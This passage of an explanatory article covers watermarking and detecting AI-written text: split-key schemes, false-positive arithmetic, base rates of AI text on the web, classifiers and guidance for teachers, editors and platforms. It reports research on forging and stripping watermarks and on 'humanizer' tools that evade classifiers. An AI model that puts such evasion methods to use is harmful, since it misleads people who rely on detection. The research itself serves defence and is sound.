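Keeping the detector private doesn't rule out forgery. Earlier research showed that outsiders can learn some watermarks from a large collection of marked text. Milis and colleagues tested this attack on their two-key watermark. They could forge the mark in most texts when its numbers depended on the two preceding tokens, but in at most 3% of texts when the numbers depended on the three preceding tokens.

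A longer context therefore defends well against this kind of forgery, but it makes the mark less robust. After random replacement of 10% of the tokens, 66% of the scores survive with the longer context, compared with 73% with the shorter one. A provider has to weigh the harm of a missed mark against that of a false accusation. For a newspaper or a school, the false accusation is usually worse, which favors the longer context.

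A genuine mark can also mislead, because watermarks survive light editing. A marked text can remain detectable after someone changes a name or reverses the meaning of a sentence. Anthropic warns that people may modify marked content or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it. Even if a watermark could not be forged and survived editing, detecting it would not show that the model wrote a particular sentence.

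### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider marks text with two keys, as in TextSeal, but uses them equally often. Anyone can use a public detector that tests for one key. The provider keeps the other key secret and can run a fuller test with both.

The two keys should leave about equally strong marks in genuine text. Ordinary editing weakens both about equally, but someone who works against the public detector changes mainly the public score. The provider can therefore look for an imbalance:

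*T* = Σ (*s*_pub − *s*_priv),

where *s*_pub and *s*_priv are a token's scores under the public and the private key. A large positive *T* suggests a forged mark, and a large negative one suggests that someone targeted the public mark for removal.

To decide whether an imbalance is larger than chance would produce, the program repeatedly flips the sign of each token's difference at random and recalculates *T*. Suppose 4 of 9,999 recalculated values are at least as large as the real one. Adding the real value to both counts gives a p-value of 5/10,000, or 0.05%. That is below the 0.1% limit that Milis and colleagues use, so the program would report tampering.

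In the editor's 400-token article, with 0.5 nats of entropy per token, a genuine mark would raise the score by about 65 under both the public and the private key. If a forger raised only the public score, by 120, the two scores would differ by 120. The standard deviation of this difference in unmarked text is about 28, so a gap of 120 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The tampering test caught most forgeries by attackers who didn't know about it. Attackers who knew about it and could see token scores did better, and their best method got past both of the provider's tests 45% of the time. Splitting the key therefore doesn't make it safe to publish token scores. When the detector gave only a yes-or-no verdict, attackers who knew about the test removed marks about as often as attackers without a detector.

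The public detector is also weaker, because the public half raises the article's score by only about 65, half as much as a single full-strength key would. That is still above the 1% threshold of 48, so the public detector would find the mark in a typical unedited article, but with little margin for editing. Anyone who disputed the public result would still need the provider to run the private test.

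Even so, the split would be an improvement for readers who now have no detector. It also isn't limited to TextSeal, since Milis and colleagues built two-key versions of green lists and SynthID-Text, and the tampering test worked on both.

### Would publicly verifiable watermarks help?

Digital signatures, such as those in C2PA metadata, already solve a similar problem for files. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with a public key that can't create new ones. A text watermark with this property would let anyone run the detector without giving them a key that could forge the mark.

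*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public verifiability from letting everyone run a detector. Public verifiability requires that outsiders can check a mark but only an authorized issuer can create one. If the public information is also enough to create a mark, detecting one no longer proves that the provider issued it.

Researchers have tried several designs:

- UPV uses separate neural networks to add and detect the watermark, so that releasing the detector shouldn't reveal how to create a mark.
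- PVMark leaves the detector and its key with the provider but adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Outsiders can then verify that the provider ran the detector correctly.
- *DHMark* itself relies on a registry to support public verification.

With PVMark, only Anthropic could run its detector, but the freelance writer could confirm that a result came from the stated test and key. That would answer part of the law firm's complaint. The proof would not rule out a false positive, because a correctly run test can still produce one by chance.

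Cryptographic signatures hidden in the words themselves would go further, but they are not ready for ordinary web text. According to Milis and colleagues, existing versions either work only if an unbroken stretch of the original text survives or become impractical to create when the wording is predictable. No version is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable all at once. A short, factual news article that someone has copy-edited is a hard case because its wording is predictable and the edits break up the original text.

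A working scheme would let the editor check the article without anyone's permission and would make forgery much less of a concern. It would still miss text that was never marked or that lost its mark in rewriting. According to *DHMark*, a positive result means the text contains evidence from an authorized issuer, not that the whole document came from that issuer unchanged.

### The cost of testing for many keys

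If every provider opened its detector, the editor, who doesn't know which model might have written the article, would have to try them all. Each test would add another chance of a false alarm.

If *m* independent detectors each have a false positive rate *a*, the chance that at least one flags an unmarked text is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*. For four detectors at 1% each, this is about 4%, which a slightly stricter threshold would correct. For a hundred, it is the 63% calculated earlier, and each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% to bring the overall rate back to about 1%.

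The stricter threshold means that each detector misses more marked text. How much more depends on the strength of the mark. This table assumes Gumbel-max sampling with three tokens of context, a choice with probabilities of 80% and 20% at every token, and random replacements:

| Marked text | Detected with one key at 1% | Detected with 100 keys at 0.01% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 tokens, unedited | over 99% | over 99% |
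| 200 tokens, unedited | 99% | 87% |
| 400 tokens, 10% replaced | 98% | 80% |
| 400 tokens, 25% replaced | just under 50% | 8% |

When a detector tests for a hundred keys, correcting for the multiple tests barely lowers the chance of detecting a watermark in a long, unedited article, but it removes much of the remaining chance for short or edited texts.

It would also weaken the split-key proposal. If a hundred providers each published half of a watermark, the threshold for a 400-token text would be about 79 above the unmarked average. The public half raises the score by only about 65, so the detector would miss most articles like the editor's, even unedited ones.

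Keys can also outnumber providers. A company that replaces its key every year has to keep testing for its old keys, or its detector will stop recognizing older texts.

### Making detectors work together

Hof describes three remedies in the EU code: routing, signposts and a shared detection service.

With **routing**, the editor submits the article once, and a central service forwards it to the relevant providers. Each provider keeps its own key, but every provider that receives the text can read it, which is a problem for an unpublished article or a confidential report. The statistical problem also remains if the service queries every provider.

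Correcting for many tests requires cooperation from the providers. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. If a hundred detectors did the same at a fixed 1% threshold, nobody could combine their results into one verdict with a 1% false positive rate. The central service would need every provider to either use a stricter threshold or share its p-values. Because p-values help forgers, the service would have to keep them private and show the editor only the combined verdict.

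**Signposts** avoid this problem. A signpost is a readable note attached to the content that identifies which detector to use, so the editor runs only one test, at the usual threshold. This could work well for PDFs and other files. But copying a paragraph can remove its signpost as easily as its metadata, so the signpost will often be missing from text of unknown origin, where the editor needs it most.

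**A shared service** would let one organization run the tests for several companies. If the organization held all the keys, it could test a text without sending it to anyone else, but a single leak could compromise every watermark. Somebody would also have to pay for the service and decide who could use it. Hof mainly argues that such arrangements need institutions, even when every company is willing to take part.

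A shared service already exists for images, video and audio. Google's public site recognizes SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Simons reports that Apple support is coming. According to Rijo, Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

Text has no known equivalent, and no known routing or signpost system. 樊 reported in October that the companies' methods and keys were incompatible, that each detector recognized only its own company's text, and that there was no timetable for a common standard. The EU code's deadline for its signatories is February 2027.

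Progress on images suggests that companies can set up shared detection quickly when they use the same technology. When OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026, it said it wanted to support verification across platforms, and by early October anyone could check those images on Google's site. Shared detection will probably be harder for text. Claude's watermark builds on Google's method, but OpenAI and Mistral developed their own, so a shared service would have to run several detectors.

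## Interpreting a result for a web page of unknown origin

If the editor has access to a detector, the reliability of its result depends on the detector's error rates, how common AI-written pages are, and how many of them carry a watermark. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, combines these numbers.

### What each answer is worth

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose AI wrote 40% of 10,000 pages like the editor's. Of those AI-written pages, 30% were watermarked, and half of those watermarks are still detectable. The detector covers every provider's watermark and wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages.

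- AI wrote 4,000 pages. Of these, 1,200 carry a mark, and the detector flags 600.
- People wrote 6,000 pages, and the detector flags 60 of them by chance.

A positive result therefore raises the probability that AI wrote the page from 40% to about 91% (600 of 660). A negative result lowers it only to about 36%, because 3,400 of the 9,340 unflagged pages are also AI-written. (The detector would also flag about 28 unmarked AI pages by chance, but including them barely changes the results.)

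In general, if *a* is the share of pages that AI wrote, *c* the coverage, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

P(AI | positive) = *acd* / (*acd* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

P(AI | negative) = *a*(1 − *cd*) / (*a*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)).

The probability that AI wrote a flagged page depends on how common AI writing is among the pages tested, as well as on the detector's error rates. If AI wrote 5% of 10,000 pages, a detector that flags 15% of AI-written pages and 1% of pages by people would flag 75 AI-written pages and 95 by people. A flagged page would then have only a 44% probability of being written by AI, though it is easy to misread the 1% false positive rate as meaning 99%.

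This table shows how the results change with other inputs, always with a false positive rate of 1%:

| AI-written pages | Coverage | Detection rate | Probability of AI after a positive | Probability of AI after a negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 91% | 36% |
| 5% | 30% | 50% | 44% | 4% |
| 40% | 30% | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| 40% | 95% | 95% | 98% | 6% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 77% | 39% |

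The last row is closest to the editor's actual position. It assumes that the editor can test for only one provider's watermark and that 10% of AI-written pages carry it. A negative result is then almost no evidence that a person wrote the page.

### Why coverage limits a negative result

Even a perfect detector misses AI text that has no watermark. If 30% of AI text is watermarked, raising the detection rate for that text from 50% to 100% lowers the probability that a page with a negative result is AI-written only from 36% to 32%. Lowering it to 6% would also require nearly all AI text to be watermarked.

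Testing more pages doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a website has 20 articles, either all by people or all by the same AI model, and the detector flags none of them. If the model left a watermark, the detector would almost certainly have flagged at least one article. But if the model left no watermark, all 20 results would be negative anyway. The probability that AI wrote the site falls from 40% to 32%, the same as after one negative result from a detector that never misses a watermark.

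Several positive results together are stronger evidence than one. If the detector flags at least three of the 20 articles, a starting probability of 40% rises to over 99%, and one of 5% rises to about 94%. This assumes that false alarms are independent, so the editor should first remove any text the articles share, such as a standard disclaimer. Running the same detector again on the same article adds no evidence, because the same key and text produce the same score.

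### False alarms when checking many pages

The value of a positive result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is poorly known for the watermarks in use. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) found in September that no provider had published its detector's calibration. OpenAI has since given only a target false positive rate of 1%.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a higher false positive rate in a small test. A detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased texts that carried no watermark, or 5.4%, with a margin of error from 3.0% to 9.7%. One of the flagged texts was a standard sentence from a typing test. In the example above, this rate would reduce the probability that AI wrote a flagged page from 91% to 65%, or from 44% to 13% if AI wrote only 5% of the pages. The test used research versions of the watermarks, so the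 rate may be quite different for Claude's or OpenAI's detector.

If a platform checked a million human-written pages with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. If AI wrote 5% of all pages on the platform, there would also be about 53,000 AI-written pages, of which the detector would flag 7,900. More than half of the flagged pages would then be human-written.

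A much stricter threshold can reduce false alarms. *TTMark* (2026), which proposes a way to strengthen existing watermarks, also tested ordinary SynthID-Text on 200-token passages from a small open-weight model. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, or about 10 false alarms per million human-written pages, the detector still found 50.3% of the marked passages. With *TTMark*'s addition, it found 73.2% of the 200-token passages and 97.7% of 400-token passages.

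A platform that mainly wants to catch unedited AI text loses fairly few detections by setting a strict threshold. It would lose more with edited text, where the watermark signal is weaker. It would also have to confirm the false positive rate with its own key, since Meta's test on a million Wikipedia passages checked the calculated rates only down to about 0.01%.

### How much web text is AI-written?

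The calculations need a starting probability, known as a base rate. Several recent surveys give estimates, but they measure different things.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the largest sample, 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that 24% of pages in the August 2026 archive contained text that AI had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues for the Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026.

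Both figures include old pages, and the share is higher among new ones. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of websites published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles and lists and estimated that about 50% were mostly AI-generated, a share that had been stable since early 2025.

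| Study | Sample | Classifiers | Share with AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram; also Binoculars for English | 24% of all pages, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% of all pages, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 |
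| Dolezal and colleagues | About 10,000 addresses a month for 33 months, English text | Pangram v3 | 35% of new websites, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020 to March 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% of new articles, early 2026 |

All four survey teams used classifiers, which make mistakes of their own, rather than watermarks. Dolezal and colleagues describe their sample as texts "without available watermarking". Most of the pages predate widespread watermarking, and outside researchers don't have the keys needed to detect watermarks.

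#### How reliable the estimates are

People almost certainly wrote the pages published before ChatGPT, so researchers can use them to measure false positives. Graphite tested its three classifiers on 15,700 such articles and found false positive rates of 1.4–1.8%. It also had three recent models write 2,000 articles each to measure how much AI text the classifiers missed. The average miss rates were below 2%, but nobody had edited these articles, so the classifiers may miss more on the real web.

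Dolezal and colleagues compared four classifiers and chose Pangram v3, which misclassified none of their test texts longer than 50 words. They judged each page by its longest paragraph, so a page could count as AI text even if only its introduction was AI-written.

Visokay and colleagues correct their estimate for classifier errors. On pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. An uncorrected count would have been badly misleading for the mixed pages.

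The estimate's range of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%, still looks too narrow. The second classifier, Binoculars, did hardly better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. For languages other than English, the correction assumes that Open Pangram finds 36% of AI text, a figure from tests on text by models from around 2023. If it finds a larger share of newer models' text, the estimate for those languages is too high. But the two classifiers tend to miss the same English texts, which pushes the estimate down.

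The surveys also disagree by more than their margins of error can explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text, about three times Pew's 10%, although both teams used Open Pangram on pages from the same archive. The detector's errors explain only a small part of the gap. If Open Pangram finds 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of other pages, correcting for those errors raises Pew's 10% to about 13%.

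Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what the teams counted. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard page elements and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Pew used the full text of each page and a different cutoff for the classifier's score.

Pew Research Center's 35% for newer pages is also weak because, according to its methodology, only 10–15% of the pages gave a publication date, and these are not a random sample of the web. The figure matches the one from Dolezal and colleagues, but the samples come from different years, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

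#### Choosing a base rate

For a recent English article on an unknown commercial website, the surveys suggest a base rate between a third and a half. The 40% in the example is therefore a reasonable guess for the editor's article, but it would be far too high for many other pages.

Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of .com pages but only 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages. The share was also lower on more central websites, meaning those that many other important sites link to. It was 11.6% among the most central sites and 27.5% among the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites.

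The base rate can be even lower in prestigious publications. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports a count by the news site Semafor of 310 guest columns in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The classifier Pangram labeled 10 mostly AI-written and another 40 partly AI-written. At a base rate of 10 in 310, a column flagged by the detector from the example would have only a one in three chance of being mostly AI-written.

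A provider could improve these estimates by running its detector on the same samples. If a classifier marked 1,000 new pages as AI-written and watermark detectors flagged 150 of them, this would suggest that coverage times the detection rate is about 15%, assuming the classifier made few mistakes. Researchers could then use this measurement in place of one of their guesses.

### What a correct positive leaves open

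So far the example has divided pages into those written by AI and those written by people, but a person's work can also carry a watermark if a model has reworded it. Suppose a model translated or heavily rewrote 600 of the 6,000 pages by people. If 30% of those 600 pages carry a watermark and the detector can find half of those marks, it correctly flags 90 pages. It also flags 54 of the other 5,400 by chance.

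The detector now flags 744 pages, 600 of which AI wrote from scratch. If a page is flagged, there is a 93% chance that a model chose much of the wording, but only an 81% chance that AI wrote the article. A better detector would not remove this difference, because the 90 translations and rewrites do contain the watermark.

The rate of such cases is unknown. Nemecek and colleagues note that measuring it would require running a provider's detector on human-written texts that the provider's model had lightly edited. Researchers with access to Anthropic's private preview could now do this.

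A watermark is also weak evidence of who came up with the ideas in a text, as in the earlier example of people who use AI to polish the English of their own research. CEPA also mentions the novelist Olga Tokarczuk, who faced a backlash after saying she had asked a chatbot how to develop something "beautifully". She later said that she uses AI only for research. Someone who gets ideas from a chatbot but writes every sentence without it leaves no watermark.

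A summary raises a similar problem. If Claude condenses a scientist's 20-page paper into 300 words, Claude chooses the words and what to leave out, but the findings are the scientist's. A watermark in the summary would not show whether the findings came from the paper or Claude invented them.

### Does Claude mark proofread text?

On 12 August 2026, Axios reported that a detector could find a mark in text even if someone had used Claude "solely to proofread, format or translate" it. The Next Web put it more bluntly in a headline telling readers that their proofread email gets a label. People soon asked whether a grammar check would make their writing look AI-generated.

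The claim has a basis in Anthropic's help page, which lists proofreading, along with translating, summarizing and converting files, among the uses after which the output "can carry a Claude mark". This warning covers both watermarks and signed metadata, and a file can receive the metadata no matter how little Claude changed.

Two days after the Axios report, Anthropic explained that the watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. If someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the mark can exist only in "the handful of corrections, which might be too few to register". The Next Web's article also includes this explanation, despite its headline.

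Anthropic's explanation is convincing for light corrections. Claude produces the whole corrected text token by token, but when it copies a sentence unchanged, each token is almost certain and carries almost no watermark signal. Suppose Claude makes 10 one-token corrections in the editor's 400-token article, each with 0.5 nats of entropy. With Gumbel-max sampling, this raises the expected total score by about 3, while the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 48 above the average for unwatermarked text. The chance of a positive result rises only from 1% to about 1.5%.

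The press's warning about translation is also justified, because Claude chooses all 400 tokens of a translation, far more than the roughly 150 needed for the average score to reach the threshold. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Claude uses a different method.

"Proofreading" can mean light or heavy changes. Asking Claude to fix the commas will probably leave no detectable mark, but asking it to "improve" a draft may result in half the sentences being reworded. Anyone who may later have to explain a detection result should keep the original draft.

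### Inconclusive results

Some detectors have two thresholds and report scores between them as uncertain. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* calls this middle range a "forensic dead zone". Using two thresholds avoids forcing a yes or no on borderline texts, but users still need to know what to do with an uncertain result.

An uncertain result is only weak evidence that AI wrote a page. In the original example, suppose that 9% of unmarked pages and 20% of marked pages fall into the middle range. By Bayes' rule, an uncertain result would then raise the probability of AI from 40% to only about 48%. Treating uncertain results as weak positives would cast suspicion on more human-written pages than AI-written ones, because people wrote 540 of the 1,032 uncertain pages.

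Some answers from a yes-or-no detector are also inconclusive. A negative for a 50-token comment or a page of sports scores is almost uninformative, because such texts contain too little evidence of a watermark even when a watermarking model wrote them.

### Rules for a teacher, an editor and a platform

How strong the evidence has to be depends on how the result will be used. A false positive that leads an editor to make an extra phone call wastes only a few minutes, but a student wrongly accused of using AI may be denied a degree.

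| User | Positive | Negative | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | Ask about the work and look at drafts; impose no penalty on this result alone | Draw no conclusion about AI use | Disregard it |
| Editor | Ask how the writer produced the text and check its sources more closely | Do not present it as proof of human authorship | Test a longer passage or other articles from the same source |
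| Platform | Add a neutral note or send the post for review; do not remove it automatically | Do not award a "human-written" badge | Take no action on the post |

#### A teacher

A teacher who tests 200 honestly written essays a year can expect two false alarms if the false positive rate is 1%. Even if a positive result had a 91% probability of being correct, about one in 11 accusations would be wrong. A correct positive could also come from a student who wrote an essay in another language and had Claude translate it, which some courses may allow.

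A positive result justifies a conversation with the student. The teacher can ask which tools the student used, look at earlier drafts and have the student explain the argument. The University of Kent's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* notes that a watermark may show whether AI was involved but does not settle authorship.

Treating a student with a negative result as cleared and an untested student as suspect would be unfair, because the first student could have used an unmarked model. After an inconclusive result, the teacher should avoid testing one paragraph after another until one is positive, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

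#### An editor

A positive watermark result for an article from an unknown website is a good reason to find the original reporting and confirm that the people quoted exist. The result does not show whether the article's facts are true. Those checks are still needed after a negative result.

If a freelancer submitted the article, the editor should ask about translation and language help before deciding whether the writer broke the publication's rules. A positive result also doesn't show that anyone broke the law. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that laws generally don't require people to disclose every use of AI.

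An editor should be especially careful about publishing an accusation. In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organizers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial classifier flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. When Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case, no one had reached a conclusive finding, but the accusation was already public. A watermark would have been different evidence, but it would not have shown who came up with the story.

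#### A platform

A platform tests far more texts than any teacher or editor, so it needs a stricter threshold and a way for people to appeal. A note such as "This text may have been processed by Claude" is more accurate than "AI-generated" and does less harm if it is wrong. Before restricting an account, the platform could require positive results on several unrelated posts, since several false alarms are much less likely than one.

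A platform would be mistaken to give a badge to posts with no detected watermark. People who use unmarked models or paraphrase AI text could get the badge, while someone who openly uses Claude to translate a post would not. The platform can still use its negative results in overall statistics if it corrects for how much AI text is watermarked and how many watermarks its detector misses.

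## Judging unmarked text by other means

When a watermark detector finds nothing, or the editor has no access to one, the editor can still run a classifier on the article, ask a provider whether its model produced something similar, or ask the writer how the article came about.

### How classifiers learn

Developers usually build a classifier by training a neural network on many texts labeled "human" or "AI" until its scores separate the two groups. But the network may learn a difference unrelated to whether a human or an AI wrote the text. If most of the human examples were restaurant reviews and most of the AI examples were essays, it might learn to recognize reviews instead.

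Emi and Spero (2024), from the company behind the classifier Pangram, describe a remedy they call synthetic mirrors. For each human review of a café, a language model writes a close match, so that style is the main remaining difference. They also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on those texts and their mirrors. They report that this cut false positives by orders of magnitude for reviews and other kinds of writing with plenty of examples.

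A simpler method, described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), needs no labeled examples. It measures the probability a language model assigns to the text and treats a high probability as a sign of AI. This can penalize people who write in plain, predictable English. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints a 2023 test in which seven detectors misclassified as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, a test for non-native English speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth graders. After ChatGPT made the vocabulary in the TOEFL essays more sophisticated, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in July 2023.

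### Accuracy on unedited text

Newer classifiers do much better. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on human and AI writing. Bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written the 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, before 2022. Three AI models wrote the others, either from a short prompt or with five samples of an author's work and instructions to imitate the style.

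| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

With zero errors in 495 passages, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The result agrees with an earlier study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which found that Pangram was the only tool tested that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

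Imitation evaded detection most often in science, where Pangram and GPTZero each missed about a quarter of the passages, compared with 1–2% in fiction. The business school Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial tools in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

Results for part of a text can contradict the result for the whole. In July 2026 a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI because Pangram had labeled a 300-word section of an essay 100% AI-written. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) denies this and reports that Pangram labeled the full essay of about 5,000 words 100% human. Averaging alone can't explain the difference, because the section is about 6% of the essay and the AI share should then have been about 6%. An editor should therefore test the whole article.

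### New models and technical writing

A watermark detector works on text from any model that uses the key, but a classifier has to learn each new model's writing patterns. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram labeled 66% of that model's scientific abstracts as fully human. Accuracy rose significantly after Pangram's update in May.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the detector Pangram on text from 23 model versions released between 2023 and 2026. Each model reduced 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT to their key points and wrote new abstracts from those points. Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate on the AI rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from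 Meta. Pangram has since retired the version they tested.

They also trained their own classifiers, with a false positive rate of 1%. One trained only on Meta's earlier models detected 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Classifiers trained on newer models also missed text by older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's latest models detected at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, which matters for the web because articles by old models stay online. Detection rates fell most when the training and test models had very different vocabularies, so a developer could compare word frequencies to tell when a classifier needs retraining.

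Mathematics is hard for classifiers as well as for watermarks. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, had recent models rewrite passages from older papers and then extracted the text from PDFs, as a reader would have to. Pangram 4 detected 69% of the AI prose but only 32% of the AI proofs. Their own classifier, trained on images of the pages, detected about 92% of both, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The formatting of formulas evidently shows stylistic habits that are lost in text extraction.

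### Edited text and non-native writers

A classifier can flag human writing that a language model has polished, just as a watermark detector can. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a Gemini model to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unpolished abstracts from 2013–15.

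Those flags correctly identify text that AI rewrote, but they are misleading as evidence of whether the researchers did their own work. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, so the figures probably overstate the risk of being flagged for someone who only uses a model to correct grammar.

Karr and colleagues then ran the AI texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade classifiers. Fewer than 4% remained detectable, similar to the percentage of watermarked answers that were still detectable after paraphrasing in Meta's test. Someone who openly uses AI to polish their own work may therefore face more suspicion than someone who uses a humanizer to disguise a fully AI-written text. However, Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized texts kept their meaning.

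The evidence on non-native writers has improved since 2023. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to a selective American master's program. They found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But these applicants probably write better English than most learners. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing, which lowered the AI scores from some detectors and raised those from others. An editor can't assume that a result for Pangram also holds for a cheaper tool.

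The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as positive. Pangram wrongly labeled at most 0.1% of essays "AI" in any year before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" as positive too raised the rate to 1.4–2.8% of essays, and 6–12% of applicants had at least one flagged essay.

### Asking a general-purpose model

The editor may not need a specialized classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose models a single document and a prompt asking who wrote it. On public test sets, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One member of the team works for Pangram's developer, but the finding that a general model can match Pangram at a lower price doesn't favor the company.

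The models also judged where a text's ideas came from, which a watermark can't show. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 97% accuracy on this question. If models are similarly accurate on ordinary web pages, they would help distinguish a translated or polished article from one that AI wrote from scratch.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The editor could use such a guess to choose which watermark detector to try. For other developers' models, at most 35% of the guesses were correct. Opus 5.5 usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, for Claude's. An editor who followed that guess would ask Anthropic, get a negative result and might wrongly conclude that a person wrote the article.

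General models give reasons for their verdicts, but the reasons can be wrong. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human-written because it contained a date from before 2022. When it used this argument on texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

### Comparing a text with stored outputs

A provider that logs its models' output can search the stored text for a match. To find paraphrases, it would use an embedding model, which represents a passage's meaning as numbers:

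1. The provider splits each answer into passages and stores the numbers for each passage, together with the time.
2. When someone submits an article, the program computes the numbers for its passages.
3. It searches for the closest stored passages and reports a match if they are similar enough.

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so it can still match the original after the watermark has disappeared. A translation could match too if the embedding model covers several languages.

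The same feature causes false matches. Thousands of people may ask for a guide to three days in Lisbon, and a travel writer's own guide will resemble some of the answers. The risk grows with the number of stored passages. Suppose a provider stores 5 billion passages, and each has a one in a trillion chance of matching an unrelated text. Each search then has a 0.5% chance of a false match, which rises to about 5% with 50 billion passages.

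Storage is a smaller problem. Five billion passages of 200 tokens take up roughly 4 terabytes as plain text, which fits on one hard drive. Searching them quickly for many users costs more. Protecting privacy is harder still, because the provider would have to keep private letters and medical questions that users may want deleted. Storing only the numbers helps, but an employer who received an anonymous complaint could still search for it to find out whether its author had used a chatbot.

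Searching a provider's stored outputs can also mistake proofread human writing for AI writing. If Claude corrects three commas in an article, its stored output is nearly identical to the writer's draft, so the article matches it almost perfectly, whereas a watermark would probably be undetectable. The provider could avoid this mistake by also storing what the user typed, but that would reduce users' privacy further.

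*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, recommends logging for general-purpose models only as a possible supplement to watermarks and metadata. Puccetti finds logging more promising in closed systems for schools, where tutors could read the logs. Outside such a system, failing to find a text in one company's logs doesn't rule out that it came from another company's model or from a model on someone's laptop.

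### Records that the writer keeps

A writer can offer evidence of a text's origin without help from an AI company. A signed record, like those used for images, can show who signed an article and that nobody has changed it since. But the signer may have pasted in AI text before signing it.

Many word processors save earlier versions of a document, so the editor could check whether the 300 words were written over two hours, with false starts, or pasted in all at once. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a writer may paste from their own notes, and someone can retype a chatbot's answer and stage a few corrections. It helps to ask the writer about changes in the version history, such as why they deleted a paragraph.

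The lack of a signature or version history doesn't prove whether a person or a model wrote a text. Most people don't digitally sign their articles, many write in programs that save no versions, and both records are lost when text is copied to a website. Treating a missing history as suspicious would mainly hurt people who didn't know they would need one.

| Method | Does the AI provider have to cooperate? | What it can establish | How it fails |
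| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | Yes, by marking text and allowing tests | A provider's model probably chose much of the wording | The model left no mark, or rewriting removed it |
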